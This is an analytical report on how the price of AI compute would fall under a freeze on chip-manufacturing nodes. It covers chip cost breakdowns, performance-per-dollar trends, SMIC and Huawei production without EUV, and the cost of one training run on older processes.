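An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reports that a server with eight H100s draws 11.3 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each chip costs about $1,000 a year. If housing the chip costs another $15,000 and it lasts four years, the total is about $45,000. An H100 can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation, it would perform about 1.26 × 10^23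 operations in four years, so 10^22 operations would cost about $3,600.

The chip accounts for 58% of that cost, housing for 33% and electricity for 9%, so even a free chip would leave 42% of the cost. The chip's price has four main parts, and a node freeze directly affects only one.

| Term | What can lower the price of compute | Effect of a node freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer cost per good die | Cheaper wafers, better yields | Blocks savings from newer nodes; yields still improve |
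| Memory | Cheaper high-bandwidth memory | None, unless the cap also covers memory chips |
| Packaging | Cheaper assembly, fewer failures | None |
| Seller's margin | Competition | None directly |
| Housing | Cheaper servers, networks and buildings | Small: newer nodes need less power and cooling per operation |
| Electricity | Less energy per operation | Blocks savings from newer nodes; better designs still save energy |
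| Speed | More transistors, better circuits | Blocks most growth in transistors per area; circuits still improve |
| Working life | Keeping chips in use for longer | Lengthens it, because replacements improve more slowly |
| Utilisation | Better software and networks | None |

A freeze is partly self-defeating because it lengthens the working life of chips. Owners replace working chips because newer ones do the same job more cheaply, so if new chips improve slowly, owners keep the old ones longer. In the H100 example, extending the working life from four years to six raises the electricity bill to $6,000 but spreads the other costs over 50% more calculation. The price of compute falls by about 30% without any better hardware.

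### What goes into the price of a chip

According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, Nvidia spends about $6,400 to make a B200, a chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. High-bandwidth memory accounts for $2,900 of this and packaging for $1,100. The two dies, which are cut from a silicon wafer and do the calculating, account for less than 15%.

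Epoch AI's published estimate assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 on TSMC's 4NP process and that 60% of the dies work. A standard wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, which leaves about 39 good ones at roughly $440 each. Two of them cost about $870, or 14% of $6,400. Another $1,500 or so pays for power components, assembly and failed packages. If a finished package fails its test, the manufacturer loses the dies and memory inside it.

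Advanced processors make up a similar share of the cost of other AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that processor dies stayed at 13 to 14% of component spending on accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon between early 2024 and late 2025, while memory's share rose from 52% to 63%. A cap on processor nodes would therefore not affect most of the manufacturing cost, unless it also restricted the memory makers' EUV machines.

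The seller's margin is the largest part of the chip price. Epoch AI's estimate implies a gross margin of about 80% on a B200, which costs $6,400 to make and sells for about $32,000. That margin leaves out Nvidia's research spending, and Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems that probably have lower margins. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) puts gross margins in the mid-70% range.

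If competition cut Nvidia's margin on the B200 from 80% to 50%, the price would fall from $32,000 to $12,800 with no change in manufacturing. Nvidia could make that 60% price cut only once, and it would raise performance per dollar as much as a little over two years of progress at the recent rate.

### How fast performance per dollar has risen

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The price of a given amount of performance therefore fell by about 33% a year.

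For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided it by the total price buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. It covered 24 chips and fitted a steady growth rate to the 12 quarterly values. To compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths, it multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore doesn't raise a chip's measured performance.

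Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced older ones in buyers' orders. The series covers only twelve quarters and includes one big product change, so it is a weak basis for a forecast. It also uses peak speeds and, for most models, one representative price per chip. Prices exclude the server, and the series doesn't account for housing, electricity or utilisation.

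In an older Epoch AI dataset of 470 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. This means the price of a given amount of performance fell by about 25% a year. For GPUs used in AI research, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the difference was not statistically significant. A fall of 25% to 33% a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of how fast this price drops without a freeze.

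### From Hopper to Blackwell on the same class of process

Nvidia's last few chips are a natural test of how much prices can fall without a new node. Its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, uses TSMC's 4N process, and its Blackwell generation uses 4NP (Tirumala and Wong, 2024, *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*). Both are custom versions of TSMC's 5 nm-class technology. According to The Next Platform, Nvidia had to refine Hopper's process for Blackwell because it could not use TSMC's 3 nm one. TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300* (2025) reports that the later GB300 also uses an optimised 5 nm process and has the same 208 billion transistors as the earlier Blackwell chip.

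| Chip | TSMC process | Transistors | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | N7, a 7 nm process | 54 billion | 0.65 in late 2023 |
| H100 | 4N, 5 nm class | 80 billion | 0.80 in early 2023; 1.00 in late 2025 |
| GB200, per GPU | 4NP, 5 nm class | 208 billion | 1.76 |
| GB300, per GPU | 4NP, 5 nm class | 208 billion | 2.33 |

The GB300 in late 2025 offered 2.9 times the performance per dollar of the H100 in early 2023, a gain of about 47% a year. That nearly matches the market-wide trend, and no new process generation contributed to it. The H100 offered only about 27% more performance per dollar than the A100 in early 2023, although it used a new process generation. Nvidia's pricing probably explains this. The margin on the H100 exceeded 85%, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, so Nvidia kept much of the benefit of the better chip.

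Pricing also contributed to the Blackwell gain. In Nvidia's headline figures for 8-bit arithmetic, a Blackwell GPU in the GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. It has 2.6 times as many transistors, so performance per transistor is about the same. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.76, so the price per GPU must have risen by a factor of only about 1.4.

If Nvidia's margin was 85% on the H100 and 80% on Blackwell, its prices fell from 6.7 times production cost to 5 times. This smaller markup would have raised performance per dollar by a factor of 1.33, and cheaper production per unit of performance would explain the remaining factor of 1.32. This split is uncertain because the two margin estimates come from different organisations. If the Blackwell margin was instead 83%, the smaller markup would explain a factor of only 1.13.

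The process also improved somewhat between the two generations, from about 98 million transistors per square millimetre in Hopper to up to 130 million in Blackwell, an increase of as much as a third. A treaty that froze processes by class would have allowed that increase, but a limit on density set at Hopper's level would have blocked it.

Most of Blackwell's extra transistors came from joining two dies in one package. Each die is about as large as a lithography machine can expose in one pass. Joining them makes a faster chip but uses twice as much silicon, so it does little by itself to make each calculation cheaper.

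The step from the GB200 to the GB300 is the clearest example of progress without manufacturing gains. Performance per dollar rose by 32%, though both chips use the same class of process and have the same number of transistors. TweakTown reports that the GB300 is 50% faster, so its price must have risen by much less than 50%.

Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on the same scale and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.38. Epoch AI prices these chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, because Google and Amazon built them mainly for their own data centres and for rent. It prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's margin. The gap between these scores and Nvidia's therefore shows how much cheaper AI chips could become for buyers if margins shrank. A Blackwell chip with an 80% margin would be five times better value if sold at production cost, though no company could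 cover its research costs at that price.

### Dally's thousandfold gain

Nvidia's chips became about 1,000 times faster at AI inference, which means running a finished model, in the decade or so to 2023. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributed the gain to four factors that multiply to 1,000:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 |
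| Better manufacturing processes, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 |
| Sparsity, or skipping numbers that barely matter | 2 |

Shorter number formats help because a circuit that multiplies short numbers is much smaller. In Dally's figures for an older 45 nm process, a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit floating-point numbers occupies 7,700 square micrometres and uses 3.7 picojoules per multiplication. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit integers occupies 282 square micrometres and uses 0.2 picojoules, so about 27 of them fit in the area of one 32-bit circuit.

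More complex instructions do more arithmetic for the same fixed amount of overhead energy. A chip uses about 30 picojoules to read an instruction and fetch the numbers for it. An early instruction then used only 1.5 picojoules on arithmetic, while a later one that multiplies small tables of numbers uses 160. This improvement doesn't require smaller transistors.

On this accounting, new processes contributed about 1.3 of the ten doublings in a thousandfold gain. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023) presents this small share as a huge change from earlier decades, when engineers mostly relied on smaller and faster transistors. Huang's law is the rapid improvement in GPUs, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. If Dally's split held under a freeze, losing the gains from new processes would slow progress only slightly.

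But the split probably understates the role of manufacturing, because better circuits also use the extra transistors that new nodes provide. Nvidia's Volta chip of 2017 had 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, while Hopper has 80 billion on 814. Between the two chips, 8-bit performance rose from 125 to 4,000 trillion operations a second, a factor of 32. If performance rises in proportion to transistors, denser silicon accounts for a factor of 3.8 and better design for a factor of 8.4. Manufacturing would then account for about 1.9 of the five doublings, or nearly two fifths.

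This second calculation may overstate the role of manufacturing, since chips use many transistors for storage and control. On the other hand, it does not count the savings in chip size and power from new nodes. A chip with 80 billion of Volta's transistors would be about four times as large and use far more power. A share between 13% and 40% seems reasonable. The Chip Letter, a newsletter on computing history, similarly concludes that progress without new processes would have been slower but still dramatic.

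The other factors will be hard to repeat. Nvidia's number formats have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4. Nemotron-4, Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter language model, scored 81.1 on a standard knowledge test with both 16-bit and 4-bit numbers, according to Tirumala and Wong. That test ran a finished model, and training usually needs more precision. Only two more halvings remain before a number has a single bit. The gain per halving has also shrunk. Dally's sixteenfold gain came largely from two halvings, while Blackwell's circuits do only twice as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones.

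There are also no easy energy savings left in instructions, because their overhead now uses less than a fifth as much energy as the arithmetic it supports. The Chip Letter predicts that AI hardware will keep improving faster than Moore's law, but that the rate of improvement will decline.

Large gains may still be possible on today's nodes. Dally described a small test chip, made on a 5 nm process, that performs 95.6 trillion operations a second for each watt, against 9 trillion for the H100. The comparison favours the test chip, which measures 0.153 square millimetres, uses 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and runs at a very low voltage. It also does not have to supply large memory stacks with data or communicate with thousands of other chips. But even a quarter of the tenfold difference would exceed the gain Dally attributes to a decade of process improvement.

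Software can improve old chips too. Nvidia's A100 became up to 2.5 times faster on standard training benchmarks in two and a half years through software alone. This raises utilisation in the price formula, and rules about factories can't prevent it.

### The cost of a transistor since 28 nm

For several decades, the cost of making a transistor fell by roughly 20 to 30% a year. If that were still happening, a node freeze would prevent much of the fall in the price of compute. Several industry sources now think transistor costs stopped falling more than a decade ago. Zvi Or-Bach reports that Milind Shah of Google told a chip conference in 2023 that transistor cost "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat". Or-Bach had made the same claim in 2014, but his company, MonolithIC 3D, promotes an alternative to shrinking transistors, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

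Bajarin, an industry analyst, estimates that each new node now makes transistors more expensive. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 to make on TSMC's 5 nm node and about $11 on A16, a node beyond 2 nm. He is much more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures. Epoch AI's assumptions for the B200 give about $4.20 per billion transistors on 4NP, close enough to Bajarin's 5 nm figure to make that figure credible.

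Rising wafer prices also make it harder for new manufacturing processes to lower the cost of a transistor. TrendForce cites two reports that put a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000 but differ on a 3 nm wafer, with one giving $20,000 and the other $25,000 to $27,000. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives a rumoured price of $45,000 for an A16 wafer. The wafer used for Blackwell costs $17,000, so a 2 nm wafer would need 1.8 times as many working transistors to match its cost per transistor, and an A16 wafer would need 2.6 times as many. Or-Bach reports that storage cells stopped shrinking at 5 nm, which makes those increases harder to achieve.

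These figures are all uncertain because foundries keep their wafer costs secret. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, an Arm researcher observed that charts showing costs rising after 28 nm all came from one consultancy's model. Bajarin's newer estimate also comes from a model. Wafer prices include the foundry's profit, and TSMC faces little competition in making the most advanced chips, so its prices may be rising faster than its costs.

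New nodes can still help AI companies when transistor costs are flat or rising, because new transistors use less energy and tighter integration lets a system do more work in the same building. Bajarin says buyers now judge hardware by throughput per watt and by the revenue a cluster can earn. In the H100 example, a new node that cut electricity use by 30% would directly lower the price of compute by less than 3%. It would save more if power limited the size of the data centre, because the owner could then spread the cost of the building over more computation. A node freeze would mainly block these savings.

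### Why compute became more expensive to rent in 2026

Production costs set only a minimum for what users pay. Most people who need large amounts of compute rent it, and rents rose in 2026 even though newer chips offered better value. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that before late 2025, the industry expected rents for Hopper chips to drop considerably as Blackwell spread. But demand for AI grew so quickly that customers had booked all capacity due to come online until August or September.

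The rent for an H100 rose from slightly under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August, and the rent for a B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, according to Silicon Data figures in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Another index shows a much larger rise for the B200, 120% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent.

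Reported rental prices also depend on whether the source records deals or advertisements. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At $2.74, the job of 10^22 operations would cost about $7,600, roughly twice the $3,600 cost of owning the hardware. The difference covers staff, financing, idle hours and profit.

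Export controls have produced an even larger price gap. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A government can therefore make compute more expensive by limiting how many chips buyers can get, without changing the process node.

These increases are consistent with a long-term fall in the price of compute. Rents can rise for a few years while fabs and power plants catch up with demand, then fall again. For a freeze lasting decades, the cost of production matters more than temporary shortages.

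### How fast prices would fall under a node freeze

The rough forecasts below combine the price formula with assumptions about each term. They start from the H100 example, cover ten years under a freeze on processor nodes, and keep housing at $15,000 and electricity at $1,000 a year. Useful speed is speed multiplied by utilisation, at the same power use. Better circuits, shorter number formats and better software all raise it.

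| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price | $26,000 | $13,000 | $6,500 |
| Working life | 6 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| Useful speed, compared with the start | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Price of compute after ten years, compared with the start | 54% | 20% | 5% |
| Average yearly fall | 6% | 15% | 25% |

The low estimate assumes that designers have used up most easy gains and that sellers keep their margins. It also assumes that owners keep chips for longer, which accounts for about half of the fall. The estimate fits the near-constant performance per transistor between Hopper and Blackwell, but it is pessimistic about design because the GB300 already improved on Blackwell without more transistors.

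In the middle estimate, competition halves the chip price. An 85% margin implies that an H100 costs $3,900 to make, so the seller would still have a 70% margin at $13,000. Useful speed rises by a factor of 2.5, as it did for the A100 in its early years from software improvements alone. The high estimate assumes that the margin falls to 40% and that engineers achieve much of the test chip's efficiency in full-sized products.

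Without a freeze, if the price kept falling 25% a year, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it would be 6% of its starting level after ten years. At the recent rate of 33% a year, it would be 2%. These trends cover chips alone, so the comparison is approximate. Under the middle estimate, a freeze would stop between two fifths and three fifths of the fall, measured in halvings of the price. Under the low estimate, it would stop about four fifths. Under the high estimate, compute would still get cheaper as quickly as it did before 2021, even with a freeze.

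The middle estimate is the most plausible for the first decade. Prices would probably fall more slowly after that, since margins cannot fall below zero, chips eventually wear out and number formats cannot go below one bit. Production on capped lines could get cheaper as fabs gain experience and pay off their equipment, which could counter this slowdown. Memory is the largest uncertainty in production costs, because it already accounts for most of them.

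A cap that also covered memory and packaging would remove some of the remaining savings, but prices would still fall as margins shrank and as design and software improved. PauseAI suggests limiting chip design too, which would address one of these three sources. That limit would be much harder to enforce than a rule about factories, because inspectors can measure the pitch of a wire, while a ban on better circuit design would need a definition of what counts as an improvement.

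### Which caps could hold the price flat

A node freeze alone would not hold the price of compute flat in any of the three estimates. A limit on the speed of each chip, as Berglas proposed, would come closer. If speed and utilisation stayed fixed while the chip price halved and chips lasted six years, the price of compute would fall by half and then level off. Further savings would have to come from cheaper ways to house or produce the chips. Companies could still buy more of the permitted chips, so a speed limit would slow the fall in price without limiting total computing power.

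A ban on new fab capacity would work by making chips scarce. One wafer yields enough good dies for about 19 B200s, so the number of wafers limits the number of accelerators. The price of compute would stay up only if demand for AI chips grew at least as fast as the computing power designers could get from each wafer. AI companies could also outbid phone makers for existing wafers, which would increase the supply of accelerators for years before the ban limited it much.

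A production quota could hold the market price flat or raise it if governments set it in H100-equivalents and tightened it when demand weakened. The rents of 2026 and the price of B300 racks in China show how much scarcity can raise prices. But a quota would not stop production costs from falling, so the gap between what a chip costs to make and what it sells for would widen every year. Anyone who made chips outside the quota would earn that difference.

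A full halt or dismantling would also raise the price, since the stock of accelerators would shrink as chips failed. The price would rise slowly at first, because owners would keep old chips running and buyers would turn to whatever chips remained legal. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 when they could not get enough accelerators. These cards are mostly useful for simpler AI work, but a quota or halt that ignored them would leave a growing supply of compute outside the cap.

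## What can be built on capped and older production lines

A node freeze would leave every permitted production line running, so companies could keep making AI accelerators on those lines for decades. The freeze's effect would depend on how good and how cheap those accelerators became. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so Chinese companies have had to find out what older equipment can do. Their results and the worked example below suggest that a large training run would cost less than twice as much on 7 nm chips as on 5 nm chips, and roughly six times as much on chips made at 28 nm, a process from about 2011.

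### Why old production lines get cheaper

The owner of a fab has to earn back its construction cost in the fab's first years. Suppose a 5 nm fab costs $16 billion, the middle of the GlobalFoundries estimate, and processes 30,000 wafers a month. Over five years it makes 1.8 million wafers, so the building and machines add about $8,900 to the cost of each wafer, about half of the $17,000 price of a Blackwell wafer. Once the owner has paid off the fab, this cost disappears, and most of the machines keep working for decades.

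Practice lowers the other costs, as engineers trace the causes of defects and get more wafers an hour out of each machine. An industry analyst quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law* said that fabs improved mainly by raising yields in the 1980s and by raising throughput in the 1990s. Throughput rose from about 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s to between 40 and 50 in 2003.

Economists describe this kind of learning with an experience curve:

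cost per unit = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). In 1994 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied seven generations of memory chips and found that costs fell by about 20% per doubling, which makes b about 0.32. They also found that little of this learning carried over from one generation to the next. A frozen industry would therefore keep learning the same process instead of starting again with each new node.

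The gains would still slow down. If a line has run for four years at a steady rate, its cumulative output doubles after four more years and again after another eight. If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, the line's cost would be 64% of today's after those 12 years. If total output instead grew by 20% a year, cumulative output would double about every four years for as long as the growth lasted. Memory chips of the 1970s and 1980s are an imperfect guide to today's processors, so the true cost reduction per doubling could be lower.

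Buyers do not always get these savings. SMIC, China's largest foundry, used only 68.1% of its capacity in early 2023 and was reportedly cutting prices on older nodes in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was using 93.7%, and its average price rose 5.7% in that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Much of the new demand came from chips that support AI hardware, such as power-management chips. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to a record $3.19 billion, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*. Wafers from old lines can therefore get more expensive even when the lines are cheap to run, because customers have no other supplier. A node freeze could put chip designers everywhere in that position until new fabs opened.

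### Printing one layer in several passes

A DUV immersion machine can print lines about 80 nm apart, measured from centre to centre, in one exposure. The densest layers of a 7 nm-class chip need spacings of about 30 to 40 nm. Fabs without EUV reach those spacings by multi-patterning.

The simplest method divides the lines between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The second set of lines has to land exactly halfway between the first. If lines and gaps are both 20 nm wide and the machine misses by 4 nm, the gaps alternate between 16 and 24 nm. This misalignment, called overlay error, can cause short circuits or weak connections.

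For the finest layers, fabs use a self-aligned method that needs only one exposure to set the spacing:

1. The machine prints lines 80 nm apart in a temporary material.
2. The fab covers them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching step removes the film from all flat surfaces, so it survives only on the sides of the lines.
4. The fab dissolves the temporary lines. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the walls are 40 nm apart.
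5. The walls serve as a stencil for etching the layer underneath.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 on the walls halves the spacing again. This adds many coating and etching steps, and uneven film makes the spacing uneven. The method produces only long parallel lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into useful pieces, and those exposures must line up too.

Each extra manufacturing step can ruin some chips. If a process adds 40 steps and each leaves 99% of the chips intact, only 67% survive all 40. If each step leaves 99.9% intact, 96% survive. A method that is routine in one fab can therefore ruin too many chips to be practical in another.

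### What SMIC makes without EUV

The best public measurements come from a phone processor that SMIC made for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut the chip open and compared it with one made on TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for N6. Its transistor fins, the thin ridges that carry current, are about 32 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC printed lines 128 nm apart and halved the spacing twice.

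heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* says SMIC now appears to expose some layers up to four times. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, from a company that also takes chips apart, concludes that N+3 is still much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

The finest wires in the SMIC-made phone processor are 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop processors, even though Intel's process is several generations ahead. A rule based only on the smallest wire spacing would rank SMIC above Intel.

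Power efficiency has not kept up with density. Huawei's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while a low-power Apple core performs 20% better on one standard test and draws 1 watt. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's design, and Apple also uses a newer TSMC process.

SMIC has some room to increase its transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process. That would take more layers of quadruple patterning, which would cost more. A later version might reach 163.6 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel already does.

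Yields are much less certain, because SMIC does not publish them. Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* reports estimates by the consultant Sam Wang for three Huawei chips, a phone processor and two AI accelerators. They range from 25% to 46% on a 7 nm-class process and from 15% to 36% on a 5 nm-class one. Production is slow too. JP Morgan, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates that Huawei's Ascend accelerator takes about eight months to make, from starting the wafer to finishing the chip. TSMC needs about three months for similar processes.

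SMIC's output probably understates what chipmakers could produce under a worldwide cap. TSMC also made its first 7 nm process without EUV, and used it to manufacture Nvidia's A100. If a treaty took EUV machines away from everyone, TSMC would run DUV lines with better supporting tools and longer experience than SMIC has.

### Huawei's accelerators

Poor yields affect large chips most, because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the share of working chips is e^(−defects per square millimetre × area). Epoch AI applies this formula to a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those processors work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same defect density.

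Huawei seems to have designed around this by using smaller dies. Its 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, joined two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950, its 2026 flagship, joins two of about 400. By the same formula, about 35% of the smaller dies would work, compared with about 18% of the larger ones, so Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

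The 950DT, the version for memory-heavy work, performs 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, about half as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Its memory is about as fast as the H100's. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT's price is around $20,000. At that price, it has less than a third of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's B300, though the two chips may be equal in memory speed per dollar.

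Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Only one of the four groups below uses high-bandwidth memory made in China.

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
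| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Together these chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The split between types is uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative. Other reports give lower totals. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites people familiar with the matter, who told Bloomberg that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, enough for 800,000 accelerators at two dies each.

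Some of Huawei's Ascend output is weak evidence about DUV production in China because many of the dies used in 2024 and 2025 were made by TSMC. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million of these dies, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported by The Decoder. The Ascend 950 is a better test because SMIC is expected to make most of its dies.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity also disagree. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives less than 20,000 for all of China in February 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats manufacturing capacity as a more immediate limit on Chinese AI chips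 than design skill. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, a Huawei rival, aims for 500,000 accelerators in 2026 and also needs wafers from SMIC. Epoch AI considers memory the tighter limit for Huawei.

### Making up for weak chips with large systems

Huawei links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 accelerators over a fast network, while an Nvidia rack links 72. A Huawei system due in late 2026 will link 8,192. On paper, its computing power equals that of about 1,200 B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks.

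The large system will not match 17 Nvidia racks on every task. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do this for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and 8 pods to a system. Data moving between pods shares connections with other traffic, which can delay it. The system also needs more switches and optical parts, which use electricity and break down.

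Software widens the gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software may improve as Chinese developers use it more, and better software would raise the value of chips already installed.

### The same training run on four nodes

A training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs 1.16 × 10^19 useful operations per second. An H100 delivers about 10^15 at the 50% utilisation used in the earlier example, so the run would take about 11,600 of them.

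The other columns of the table imagine the H100's circuits rebuilt on an older process. Nobody has built such chips, so the figures depend on these assumptions:

- The number of full-size chips that replace one H100 comes from the transistor densities and clock speeds of Nvidia's own chips at each node.
- Wafers cost $17,000 at 5 nm and $9,300 at 7 nm, in line with the model in CSET (2020), a report from a Georgetown University research centre. The example assumes $4,000 at 16 nm and $3,000 at 28 nm. At every node, 60% of chips work.
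- The H100 costs $3,900 to make, including $440 for silicon and about $1,800 for memory. Total memory stays the same at every node, while packaging and other parts grow with the number of chips. The seller keeps an 85% margin.
- The same calculation takes 1.4 times as much energy at 7 nm, 3 times at 16 nm and 6 times at 28 nm. The $15,000 for housing each H100 grows in the same proportion.
- Hardware lasts four years, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

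| | 5 nm | 7 nm | 16 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that replace one H100 | 1 | 1.8 | 5 | 12 |
| Chips for the run | 11,600 | 21,000 | 58,000 | 139,000 |
| Power | 16 MW | 23 MW | 49 MW | 97 MW |
| Price of all the hardware | $475 million | $650 million | $1.3 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Electricity for 100 days | $3 million | $4 million | $9 million | $19 million |
| Cost of the run | $36 million | $49 million | $101 million | $210 million |
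| Cost compared with 5 nm | 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.9 |

The cost of the run includes electricity and the share of the hardware's lifetime that the run uses. Going back to 16 nm roughly triples that cost, and going back to 28 nm multiplies it by about six. Silicon is a minor expense at every node, because wafers made on older nodes are cheap enough to make up for holding fewer transistors. Most of the added cost comes from packaging, housing and cooling more chips.

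Huawei's 950DT provides a rough check on the example at 7 nm. Two of them match the H100's speed on paper and would cost about $40,000 at Epoch AI's assumed price, compared with about $35,000 for the 1.8 chips in the example.

The 28 nm estimate is the least reliable. It assumes that 139,000 chips work together as efficiently as 11,600, but a larger network would probably waste more time. If utilisation fell by half, the run would cost about 12 times as much as at 5 nm. The estimate overstates energy use, though. It allows about 700 watts per chip, including the chip's share of the server, whereas Nvidia's 28 nm accelerator, the M40, drew 250 watts.

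Old chips are much worse than new chips made on old nodes. Epoch AI compares the H100, which cost $34,000 in 2022, with the P100, a 16 nm chip that Nvidia sold for $5,700 in 2016. The H100 did 17 times as much calculation per dollar, so it was about 100 times as fast. The same training run would take almost 1.2 million P100s, which would cost $6.6 billion. The chips alone would draw about 350 MW.

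CSET estimates that running AI on older AI chips or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times as much as on leading-edge AI chips. That range fits hardware such as the P100. But much of the difference between the P100 and a modern chip comes from newer number formats and circuits, which designers could still put on new chips if a cap sent fabs back to 16 nm.

### Money, power and memory

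At 28 nm, the hardware for this run costs $2.8 billion, which is too much for hobbyists and most companies but not for most governments. For anyone who wants to hide the run, power use is a bigger obstacle than cost. At every node in the table, the run draws more than roughly ten megawatts, the level above which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find a site.

A training run at the MIRI draft treaty's limit would be a hundredth of the size and harder to find. At 28 nm, it would need about 1,400 chips, $28 million of hardware and 1 MW of power. So even if chip manufacturing were capped at 28 nm, training runs at that limit could be hidden.

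Memory limits whole industries more than single projects. The H100s in the example carry about 930,000 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, worth $14 million at $15 a gigabyte. That much memory is about 4% of what Epoch AI estimates Chinese memory makers would supply for Huawei's 950DT in 2026. But Huawei wants to make millions of accelerators, and if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its computing output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

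China is short of memory because of export controls. Under a worldwide freeze on processor nodes, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could sell memory to everyone, and the shortage would ease.

### Larger packages and more wafers

Chipmakers can also put more silicon into each accelerator, as Nvidia did by joining two full-size dies in Blackwell. TSMC plans to offer packages with 5.5 times the area of one such die in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028, according to Epoch AI. Some of that area goes to memory. Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the Ascend 950, while transistor density rises by only about 20%. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies and more dies per package.

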